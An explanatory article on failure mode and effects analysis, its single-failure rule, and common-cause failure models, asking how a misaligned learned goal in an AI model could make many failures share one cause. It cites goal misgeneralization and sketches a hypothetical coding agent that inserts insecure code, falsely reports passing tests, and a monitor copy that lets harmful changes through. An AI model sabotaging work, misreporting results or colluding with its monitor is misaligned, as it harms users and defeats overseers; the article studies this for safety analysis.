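# Why a misaligned learned goal violates the single-failure assumption of failure mode and effects analysis

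## What failure mode and effects analysis is, and what a learned goal is

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for predicting how a system can fail. Engineers divide the system into items (parts, functions or subsystems), list the ways each item can fail, and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They record the results in a table. The method began in military and space engineering and spread to cars, food and health care. AI safety researchers have started to use it too.

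Training can leave an AI model with a goal that nobody intended. This is a problem for the method because a goal can affect much of what the model does, so failures on many rows of the table may have the same source.

### Where the method comes from

Accounts of its origin conflict. The US armed forces set out a procedure in 1949, and Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, counts from that year, though he found that authors disagree about both the date and the inventor. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written under a Defense Department contract, credits NASA instead. NASA was at least an early user. Engineers on the Apollo program had NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) to help them pick out the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the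 crew. (The extra C, for criticality, means that the analyst also ranks the failures.)

The best-known version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), whose vocabulary engineers still use. Richard Harpster, commenting on Barsalou's article, writes that many people consider it the grandfather of the current standards and that the department cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement.

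### How an analyst fills in the table

The analysis can start from a system's parts or from its functions. In the hardware approach, the analyst uses the drawings and parts list to ask how each part might fail, usually working upward from the smallest parts to the whole system. In the functional approach, the analyst lists what the system has to do and asks how each output could go wrong, usually working downward. The Reliability Analysis Center recommends the functional approach when designers have a block diagram but have not yet chosen the hardware. It is also the natural choice for an AI model, which has billions of numerical parameters and no schematic showing what each one does.

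In a failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst first defines the system and what counts as a failure of it, then draws block diagrams that show which functions depend on which. The Department of Defense supplied a checklist for considering whether each item could operate too early, fail to operate when needed, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or give a degraded one. Each credible failure becomes a row in the worksheet. While tracing the effects of a row, the analyst treats that failure as the only one in the system.

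A relief valve from the Space Shuttle makes a good example. The Shuttle's main propulsion system carried a supply of pressurised helium, with a regulator to control the pressure. If the regulator let too much through, a relief valve downstream was supposed to open and vent the excess. Rearranged under the standard columns, one entry for that valve in the Shuttle's *Failure Modes Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2001) comes to this:

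| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Helium relief valve, 850 psi |
| Function | Vents excess pressure if the upstream regulator fails to regulate |
| Failure mode | Fails to relieve |
| Cause | Structural failure of a piece part, binding, contamination, rupture of the sense line |
| Local effect | None from this failure alone |
| End effect | If the regulator also fails high: burst helium line, possible loss of crew and vehicle |
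| Detection | A ground check of the valve would require invasive testing; gas sensors can pick up a large helium leak |
| Compensating provision | The regulator, as long as it works; a crew procedure for isolating leaks |
| Severity | 1R2 on the Shuttle's own scale, where R stands for redundancy |

A failure mode is what an observer would see, and a cause is the reason for it. In an example from the Reliability Analysis Center, a transistor has an open circuit (the mode) because the die inside it is cracked (the mechanism). The local effect is what happens to the item itself, and the end effect is what happens to the whole system. Full worksheets have a column between them for the effect on the next level up. A compensating provision is anything that cancels or reduces the effect, such as a backup part, an alarm or an action by the operator. The Department of Defense used four severity categories,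 from catastrophic (a failure that may cause death or the loss of the aircraft, tank or ship) to minor (a failure that only leads to unscheduled repair), and told analysts to judge by the worst potential consequence.

One item can take up several rows. A second entry for the same valve, also in the *Failure Modes Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2001), lists the failure mode in which the valve fails to reclose. Engineers rated this one 1/1, more critical than the first, because escaping helium could overpressurise the aft compartment even if nothing else failed.

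In the first entry, the engineers also noted that contamination can make the regulator fail high and can stop the relief valve from relieving pressure. The valve is there to protect against a bad regulator, but the same dirt could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### From the table to decisions

A long table needs an order of priority, and many analysts get one from a risk priority number (RPN), the product of three ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Lindsey (2024), in *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses scales that run up to 5, with 5 the worst:

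RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

An occurrence rating of 2 means a probability of failure between 0.02 and 0.15. A severity of 4 means a major impact on the mission. On the detection scale, which at Goddard also covers prevention, 1 means the crew or the system will certainly catch the failure and deal with it, and 5 means nothing will.

A failure mode with severity 4, occurrence 2 and detection 1 has an RPN of 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, out of a possible 125. Lindsey uses these ratings as an example of a mistake. She argues that if the safeguards are certain to work, the failure should be rarer or its consequences milder than the other two ratings imply, and that if those two ratings are right, detection should be at least 3. Raising detection to 3 triples the RPN to 24, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

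So an RPN is a way to sort rows, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measurement. Where engineers have real failure rates they can do better. The Department of Defense defined a criticality number for each failure mode,

C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the failure rate of the part, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that the failure leads to the stated loss, and t is the operating time. In an example from the Reliability Analysis Center, a transistor fails 0.12345 times per million hours, and 9% of those failures are open circuits. If an open circuit always meant losing the mission (β = 1), a 1,000-hour mission would give C = 1 × 0.09 × 0.12345 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. Even here the β values come from the analyst's judgement.

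After ranking the rows, the analyst lists the catastrophic and critical failure modes and, separately, the single failure points, which are items that have no backup and whose failure brings down the system. Designers try to remove these. Where they could not, the Department of Defense required a written case for accepting the design that covered the features that make the failure unlikely, the tests and inspections that would reveal it, and the record of similar designs. The table also informs test plans, maintenance schedules and troubleshooting guides.

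The number of rows in an analysis depends partly on who prepares it. After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA had McDonnell Douglas redo the Shuttle's analyses without looking at the originals. For the subsystem that stored hydrogen and oxygen for the fuel cells, the company's *Independent Orbiter Assessment* (1988) began with 162 worksheets to NASA's 92, although both teams could look up the tanks, valves and pipes in the same drawings. After the contractor grouped similar items as NASA did and the two sides talked, the counts were 77 and, in an updated NASA list, 67. The two teams still disagreed over 27 entries. Thirteen disagreements came from different instructions for preparing the analysis, eight from components inside the tanks that NASA had not covered, four from different ways of grouping failures, and two from a question about where ground operations belonged.

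### What a learned goal is

FMEA developed around parts that work until they break. According to a draft NASA procedure, analysts typically assume that an item was properly made and was working just before it failed, although the drafters thought this too generous for spacecraft. Software fits this pattern less well because it does not wear out. According to a NASA software handbook, "It is either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)!" The Department of Defense left software out of its 1980 standard. The current international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and human action in any combination.

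A goal that a model picks up in training would be a fault of the already-broken kind. Developers train a modern AI model instead of programming its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and run it on many examples. A scoring rule measures how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. This repeats until the behaviour scores well. The developers write the scoring rule, but nobody writes a goal into the model.

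A good score does not show what the model has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by writing f(θ) for the network with weights θ. Training looks for a θ that scores well on the training data, but two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well there and behave differently on inputs that training never covered. Which one the developers get depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random initial weights.

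Their main example is an older agent, far simpler than current models, that acted in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from one episode to the next. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. At test time the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its reward fell further below zero. It could observe the negative reward, and it had the skill to explore and find the right order. In training, though, the goals "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other bot" had led to the same behaviour, and the agent kept pursuing the second at test time.

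For comparison, the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure was a loss of ability, and an agent that stands still or wanders at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert did much worse because it was still competent.

This happened even though the rewards were correct throughout. The outcome is not inevitable, however. In a simpler game in the same paper, a similar fault disappeared when the agents trained on longer episodes, which included the situation in which the other agents had failed.

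A learned goal is a lasting disposition, acquired in training, that steers a model's choices toward some outcome across different tasks. It is misaligned if it steers toward outcomes that the developers or users did not intend and would reject. Neither definition requires the model to have wishes or to store the goal as a sentence inside the network. Shah and colleagues also attribute goals to a model based on its behaviour, whether or not the model represents them internally. Their notion is weaker in one respect, since it applies to behaviour in a given setting and need not extend to other tasks. The sphere agent shows that a model can have a wrong goal even after correct training, but because the agent had only one task, this example doesn't establish whether a single goal can steer a model across many kinds of work.

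### Why AI developers borrow methods like FMEA

In many industries, a company must argue that a dangerous system is safe before running it. It often does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI model, the top claim might be that a coding agent will not sabotage the software it works on. Narrower claims support the top claim, and tests and analyses support the narrower claims. Many of the narrower claims are about safeguards, which are any measures to prevent, detect or limit harm from the model.

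An FMEA table suits this purpose because it requires no record of past accidents, which a new model does not have, and an outsider can check it row by row. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites both the 1980 military procedure and a 2025 project that applied FMEA to the process of developing machine-learning systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a competing method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which the analyst looks for unsafe control of the system as well as broken parts.

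An FMEA table for the coding agent might list three failures: the agent slips insecure code into a program, the agent falsely reports that the tests have passed, and a second copy of the model, which the company uses to monitor the first, lets a harmful change through. Each failure has a sensible safeguard when considered alone. A human reviews the code, a script reruns the tests, and an auditor samples the monitor's decisions. But all three failures could have the same cause, a goal that the model acquired in training. How well does a method that studies failures one at a time work when many of them share a cause?

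## What the single-failure rule says and where independence enters

How much a shared cause undermines an FMEA depends on how engineers use the table. An analyst filling in a row studies one failure at a time and doesn't need to assume anything about how often failures occur together. Engineers make such assumptions later, when they rank the rows, combine their probabilities or rely on a back-up.

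### The rule and its exceptions

In the classic wording, from the Department of Defense's 1980 procedure, an item's failure is "to be considered the only failure in the system" while the analyst traces its effects. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) kept the rule when it updated the military procedure. Under SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), the analyst fails each function "one at a time" and assumes that all other components perform as designed.

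A machine has two cooling-water pumps. Pump A runs all the time, pump B starts if A stops, and either can supply enough water on its own. In the row for A, the analyst assumes that A has stopped and that everything else works, including B. The local effect is that A delivers no water. The end effect is that the machine switches to B and stays cool.

The Department of Defense put several exceptions in the same paragraph as the rule. Under one of them, if a failure can't be detected, the analyst has to add a second failure and check whether the two together could be critical or catastrophic. Suppose the bearing of pump B has seized. Nothing looks wrong while pump A runs, so B can stay broken until the next test or until A stops. SAE uses the term "exposure time" for the period between checks that a function works, and a second failure is more likely when that period is long.

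For a back-up or safety device, the analyst must also assume the failure that made it necessary, because a back-up that fails when nobody needs it has no effect. The row for pump B therefore begins with pump A already stopped, and its end effect is loss of cooling. The Shuttle engineers likewise wrote that a stuck relief valve could lead to a burst helium line if the regulator also failed. The Department of Defense told analysts to mark such end effects on the worksheet as the result of a double failure.

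The last exception is much wider, because it also required analysts to identify multiple failures that could have critical or catastrophic results. The paragraph has no limit on how many failures to combine and no method for finding the dangerous combinations, so a literal reading would bring back everything the single-failure rule leaves out.

An analyst can apply all these exceptions without considering whether one event could cause both failures. The exception for back-ups comes closest to requiring this. It covers "the failure conditions which resulted in the need" for the back-up, which an analyst could read narrowly, as "A has stopped", or broadly, to include the reason A stopped. If silt in the water wore out A, the broad reading would require the analyst to work out how B would perform in silty water.

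### Why analysts study failures singly

The paragraph gives no reason for the rule, but simple counting supplies one. With n failure modes there are n rows, n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations, since each failure mode is either present or absent. Suppose that a system has 200 failure modes and that an analyst needs ten minutes for each case:

| Cases to study | Number for n = 200 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
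| Single failures | 200 | 33 hours |
| Pairs | 19,900 | about 3,300 hours |
| Triples | 1,313,400 | about 219,000 hours |
| All combinations | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | about 2.7 × 10⁵⁹ hours |

One analyst would need about a week to examine the single failures, more than a year and a half for the pairs, and more than a hundred working years for the triples. Some combinations are impossible, because a valve can't be stuck open and stuck closed at once, but excluding them still leaves far too many to examine. If the 200 failure modes belonged to 100 items with two incompatible modes each, about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations would remain.

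So analysts can't study everything. Whether they lose much by stopping at single failures is a separate question, and the answer depends on probability. Two failures are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that each of the 200 failure modes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during a mission and that they are all independent. Any particular pair then has a one in a million chance of occurring. Adding up the 19,900 pairs gives an expected 0.02 pairs per mission, against 0.2 individual failures, so an analyst who ignores pairs leaves out events about a tenth as common as the single failures in the table. This is reassuring only if the failures are independent, because pairs can be far more common when failures share causes.

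The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its guidance page *FMEA/FMECA* that analysts who consider equipment failures one at a time may overlook important combinations. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) go further in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA guide, and argue that disasters caused by several frequent, nearly harmless events together are often a greater danger than a rare event that is disastrous by itself.

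### Two assumptions that share a word

The international standard used to contain the sentence "Each failure mode is treated as independent." It appears in IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), the edition before the current one. This could be a procedural assumption, that the analyst studies each failure mode separately, or a statistical one, that one failure doesn't change the chance of another.

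Filling in an FMEA row requires only the procedural assumption. The conditional statement "If A stops and everything else works, B keeps the machine cool" is true as long as B is powerful enough and starts in time. Silt that wears out both pumps makes it less likely that everything else will be working when A stops, but the statement is still true.

"Independence" has another meaning in the block diagrams that analysts draw before they start on the table. The Department of Defense wanted a diagram that showed the "series dependence or independence" of functions, meaning whether one function has to work for another to be of any use to the system. Pumps A and B would appear side by side in such a diagram, even if they drew water from the same dirty tank, because either can do the job without the other.

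IEC concluded in 2006 that FMEA is unsuitable for dependent failures and suggested other methods, including fault tree analysis and Markov analysis. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Markov analysis models a system as moving between states, such as "both pumps work" and "only pump B works", with a probability for each move. The 2006 edition also has a separate clause on common-cause failures (6.1), alongside clauses on human factors and software errors.

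The IEC dropped that clause heading in the 2018 edition. Common-cause failures now appear in an annex, in the title of a sample report listing parts of a power supply unit that might fail from a common cause. Another annex relates FMEA to other methods. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance but set no requirements.

### Where the statistical assumption comes in

Suppose a thousand of the two-pump machines each run for a year without repairs, and pump A fails in 10 of them and pump B in 10. If the failures are independent, the expected number of machines in which both pumps fail is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1, or one machine in ten thousand.

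Now suppose that in two of the thousand machines, silt from the shared tank wears out both pumps. Each pump still fails in 10 machines, so an analyst would see the same failure rate as before. But two machines lose their cooling, twenty times as many as expected if the pumps failed independently.

**Ranking the rows.** The criticality number of a failure mode includes a factor β, the probability that the failure leads to the stated loss. For pump A that loss is loss of cooling, which happens only if pump B has failed too, so β is the probability that B has failed given that A has. If the pumps fail independently, β is 0.01. With the silt, B has failed in 2 of the 10 machines in which A has, so β is 0.2. On the Department of Defense's scale, this moves the effect from a "possible loss" (β up to 0.1) to a "probable loss" (β above 0.1).

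Since A fails with probability 0.01, its criticality number rises from 0.0001 to 0.002. Suppose the table also has a row for a pipe joint, which bursts with probability 0.0005 and always stops the cooling when it does. If the failures are independent, the joint is five times as critical as the pump, but with the silt it is a quarter as critical. An analyst who took β from B's own failure record would tell the designers to work on the joint first. The Department of Defense advised analysts to use criticality numbers only as indicators of relative priority, because the numbers depend on subjective judgements, but in this case the relative priority is itself wrong.

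The row for B also rises to 0.002 because of the same two machines. One filter on the tank would deal with the shared part of both rows, even though they look like separate risks needing separate repairs.

An FMEA doesn't combine the probabilities of individual failures into a probability that the whole system fails. The UK Ministry of Defence tells engineers who want that figure to build a fault tree or an event tree (a diagram that branches forward from an initial event). Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home. The result was so low that NASA was discouraged from doing more calculations of this sort, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident.

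A fault tree for the machine would have "loss of cooling" at the top and the two pump failures below, joined by an AND gate because both must happen. Drawing the tree doesn't remove the assumption of independence. An analyst who enters 0.01 for each pump and multiplies gets 0.0001, the same wrong answer as before. Stamatelatos and colleagues show how to include the dependence by replacing "B fails" with "B fails, given that A has failed". This gives 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which agrees with the two machines in a thousand. They also suggest looking for sets of failures that would bring down the system and involve identical parts, such as identical valves, because a single manufacturing defect could make all the parts fail together.

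Failures that coincide undermine redundancy, but in a system without redundancy, a shared cause can make the system more reliable than independence predicts. If the machine needed both pumps, independent failures would stop about 20 machines in a thousand. With the silt, about 18 would stop, because two of pump A's failures occur on machines where pump B has also failed.

The analyst credits a back-up by writing "pump B" in the compensating provisions column of pump A's row. This step is easy to overlook because it involves no arithmetic, but it keeps pump A off the list of single failure points and gives the designers less reason to look at pump A again.

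The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a real entry of this kind, from the analysis of a ship's ballast system. The ship takes in water through openings in the hull called sea chests. For a partial blockage of one sea chest, the analyst noted that there were three others and rated the failure as merely "incipient", citing the redundancy and the ease of detection. But all four sea chests draw on the same sea, and weed or ice could clog several at once. The rating may still be right, for instance if the sea chests are far apart or at different depths, but the number of sea chests isn't enough to establish this.

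An engineer can credit a back-up that isn't fully independent, as long as it usually works when the first item has failed. If the pumps are independent, B works in 99 out of 100 such cases. With the silt, it works in 80 out of 100, so B is still worth having, but an engineer who promised 99 would be badly wrong.

### What survives a shared cause

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the primary use of the method (in the version with criticality rankings) is to verify that the failure of a single component can't cause a catastrophic failure of the system. A shared cause doesn't undermine this use. Even if silt can stop both pumps, neither pump can stop the cooling by failing alone. But the analysis doesn't show that no single cause can stop the cooling, because silt is not a component and so has no row.

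The table also remains a good guide to what each failure does, how an operator would notice it, what a mechanic should check, and which items have no back-up. A shared cause undermines the uses that depend on how failures coincide: ranking items with back-ups by priority, estimating the probability that the system fails, and accepting a design because it has redundancy.

Some of the missing information may already be in the table. The Department of Defense required analysts to list the probable causes of every failure mode, so a careful analyst would write "silt" on the rows for both pumps. But the single-failure rule gives analysts no reason to compare the two entries. SAE has analysts group rows with identical consequences, which helps in diagnosing faults, but a single cause can have effects in many such groups. Sorting the rows by cause would show shared causes more directly, and the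 power-supply report in the 2018 standard is roughly such a list.

Sorting the rows by cause reveals a shared cause only if someone has thought of it and entered it in matching words. In the coding agent's table, the three rows might list their causes as "insecure code in the training data", "misreading of test output" and "weak monitor". Each is plausible, but sorting would reveal no shared cause, even if the agent and its monitor had the same learned goal.

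## How engineers model failures that share a cause

Failures that share a cause are usually dependent, so P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B), as with the two cooling pumps and the silt in their tank. Nuclear engineers have put a lot of work into estimating P(A and B), because reactors rely on redundant pumps, valves and generators. The problem is harder for software engineers, because the shared cause is usually a design mistake.

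### Root causes and coupling factors

Suppose a tank has two relief valves, either of which could vent enough to keep the tank from bursting. A technician sets both valves using a written calibration procedure, but an error in the procedure makes their opening pressure too high. When the pressure rises, neither valve opens in time.

NUREG/CR-5485, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to the subject, treats a common-cause failure like this one as a root cause plus a coupling factor. The root cause is the error in the procedure. The coupling factor is the use of that procedure for both valves, which exposed both to the error. Engineers can correct the procedure if they know it is wrong, or they can have a second technician set the second valve by a different method, which also helps against errors nobody has found yet.

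Failure records often omit the root cause. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from the commission in which a pump fails because of high humidity. Maintenance staff had left the pump's control cabinet badly sealed, and a steam leak later made the room humid. The bad seal is a conditioning event, which makes the pump more likely to fail but has no visible effect at first, and the leak is the trigger. The relief valve example has the same structure, since the valves could be at the wrong setting for years before the pressure rose.

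Engineers call a dependency intrinsic when it is part of the design. If both cooling pumps run on one power supply, an analyst can see this in the drawings and add "power supply fails" to the fault tree as an event that stops both. Common-cause models cover the remaining shared causes, which analysts know exist in general but can't list one by one. Analysts account for these with a parameter estimated from past failures.

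Digital control systems can have both kinds of dependency. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes a controller failure that disables several components, perhaps in different systems, as an intrinsic dependency and recommends modelling it explicitly. If redundant channels run software that does the same job and all fail for the same reason, that is a common-cause failure in the usual sense.

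### The beta-factor model

The simplest parameter is the beta factor, β, the share of an item's failure probability due to causes that also fail its redundant partners. (It is unrelated to the β in the military criticality number.) If an item fails with total probability Q, βQ comes from shared causes and (1 − β)Q from causes that affect only that item.

Two redundant items can both fail because a shared cause disables them, with probability βQ, or because each fails for its own reason, with probability (1 − β)Q × (1 − β)Q. Adding these gives

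P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

The sum counts a few cases twice, but too few to matter when Q is small. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001, for a total of about 0.0011. If the two items failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0001. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the cases in which both items fail, even though they cause only a tenth of each item's failures.

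The model also shows how little a designer gains by adding more back-ups:

| Redundant items | P(all fail) if independent | P(all fail) with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

A third item lowers the probability by about 7%, because βQ stays the same however many items there are. Halving β to 0.05 with only two items lowers the probability much more, to about 0.0006.

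The lower rows of the table are too pessimistic if some shared causes disable two items but leave the third working. The alpha-factor model adds these intermediate cases, with a separate number αₖ for the share of failure events in which exactly k items of a group fail. An analyst can calculate each αₖ from plant records by dividing the number of events that disabled exactly k items by the total number of failure events.

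### Where the parameters come from

Idaho National Laboratory keeps the US records of common-cause events for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the current estimates rest on events going back to 1997. Ma and colleagues found that these events have become rare, falling from an average of 32.8 a year between 1997 and 2001 to 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Analysts therefore have less and less data to work with, and Ma and colleagues think a new method may be needed.

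Pooling the data gives larger samples but hides differences. Ma and colleagues found that the starting estimates for pumps were 40–70% lower than those for all components together, while those for strainers (screens that keep debris out of water systems) were two to three times higher. Environmental causes are also much more likely than faults inside a component to disable several items at once.

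Wishart and colleagues found several problems with sorting the records by cause. The database allows only one cause per event, although failures often have several. The coding is also inconsistent. In one event, the record for the common-cause failure lists a manufacturing error as the cause, while one of the three records for the individual failures lists wear. Dividing scarce data into smaller groups also makes the estimates very uncertain. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, which roughly means the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. Wishart and colleagues would treat such parameters as undetermined.

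Wishart and colleagues also argue that some of these events should be modeled explicitly rather than through a parameter. When debris blocks a plant's water intake, several components can fail at once, and the resulting alpha factor for extreme environmental stress is about ten times the average. Since the cause is a known event, they would work out which components it disables. When engineers can identify a shared cause, modeling it directly is better than using a parameter averaged over many other causes.

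Analysts must decide which components belong in the same group before they can apply any parameter. The American standard for nuclear risk analysis lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as factors to consider. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* acknowledges that no guidance exists on how much each factor should count, so the groups in the commission's own models depend on the modellers' experience and whatever plant information they have.

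Those models mostly group components that do the same job in the same system. They leave out causes shared between different systems, even where the systems contain similar valves or circuit breakers, because the groups would become too large and there would be too little data. NRC calls this choice "nonconservative", meaning that it can understate the risk. A preliminary review found that only about a tenth of recorded common-cause events involved more than one reactor unit. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) therefore includes a provisional rule for similar components in different units at one site, which is to multiply the usual parameters by 0.1.

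### Design faults and the Knight–Leveson experiment

Two copies of a program with the same wrong formula fail on exactly the same inputs, unlike two pumps of the same design, which wear out at different times. A second copy of the program therefore gives no protection against the mistake. In N-version programming, separate programmers write N versions of a program from one specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer.

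In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this hope statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions (for instance, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

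Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, about a tenth of the actual number.

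The gap is much wider for larger groups. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, so independent failures would have coincided on about two inputs. The two programs failed together on 325, even though their programmers worked at universities on opposite sides of the country.

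Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. To find out whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form and check whether it is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot to check for 180°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second program failed this way, the first did too.

Other coincident failures had less obvious causes. Four programs mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. This shared mistake made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. Comparing the programs for matching errors is therefore a poor way to estimate how often they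 fail together.

Systems of three programs that voted still failed less than a tenth as often as single programs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives average failure rates of 0.00004 for the three-program systems and 0.0007 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have understated the risk by a factor of about 40.

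### The dispute over the result

Proponents of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), rejected the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also had a competing result from a UCLA study of six versions in six programming languages, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

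Knight and Leveson replied nearly five years after first presenting the experiment. They objected that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. The cosine mistake shows why that difference matters. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that UCLA's specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

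David Eckhardt of NASA led a larger experiment, and his group also rejected independence. The experiment used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, warns against applying to software the assumption of independence that engineers generally accept for physical wear.

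The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines can't establish what happens in large industrial systems, and Knight and Leveson had said that their result might not extend to other applications. But the critics had no experiment showing that better methods make failures independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in the technique has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. If one model writes all the versions, though, they have more in common than the students' programs did.

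Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't establish that programs fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical systems need. In civil aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours. Suppose that two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in a thousand is shared, they will fail together once in a hundred million hours, ten times too often. To meet the limit, no more than about one failure in 10,000 can be shared. Checking this would require observing tens of thousands of failures, which at 100,000 hours each means running the programs for billions of hours.

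### Why separate work can produce shared failures

In 1985, Eckhardt and Larry Lee found a mathematical reason to expect the pattern that Knight and Leveson observed. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen programmer writes a version that fails on it. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both versions fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs that the system might receive gives

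P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the probability that a single version fails on a random input. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is what an engineer would get by assuming independence. Since a variance can't be negative, the true answer is never lower than the first term, and equals it only if every input is equally hard.

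Suppose that 98% of inputs are so easy that no programmer gets them wrong, and that half of all programmers get each of the other 2% wrong. A single version then fails on a random input with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Two versions both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, fifty times the 0.0001 that independence predicts. Yet the programmers never communicated, and on any given input one programmer's success has no effect on the other's. The failures are dependent because the same inputs are hard for both programmers. One version's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other version more likely to fail too.

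Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programmers who deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method gets its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example, suppose the second method also fails half the time on 2% of inputs, but on a different 2%. Then the two versions never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard inputs are hard for both methods, the probability that both versions fail is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, still 25 times worse than independence. The gain therefore depends on how much the methods' hard inputs overlap, and even methods that look very different may share many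 of them.

### Separation, diversity and reviews

One precaution is to separate redundant items by putting them in different rooms, connecting them to different power supplies, or having different people maintain them at different times. A fire or a careless technician is then less likely to affect more than one. But separation doesn't protect against a flaw in a shared design, and some other causes can still affect separated items. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

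Diversity means using items that differ in design or manufacturer. It addresses design flaws, but the items are rarely different in every respect. Some reactors have some emergency feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines. In 1998, both kinds failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee because of their packing, the material that seals the pump shaft. The NRC advises against modelling shared subcomponents such as packing explicitly, because the data are sparse, and asks analysts to treat them as a source of uncertainty.

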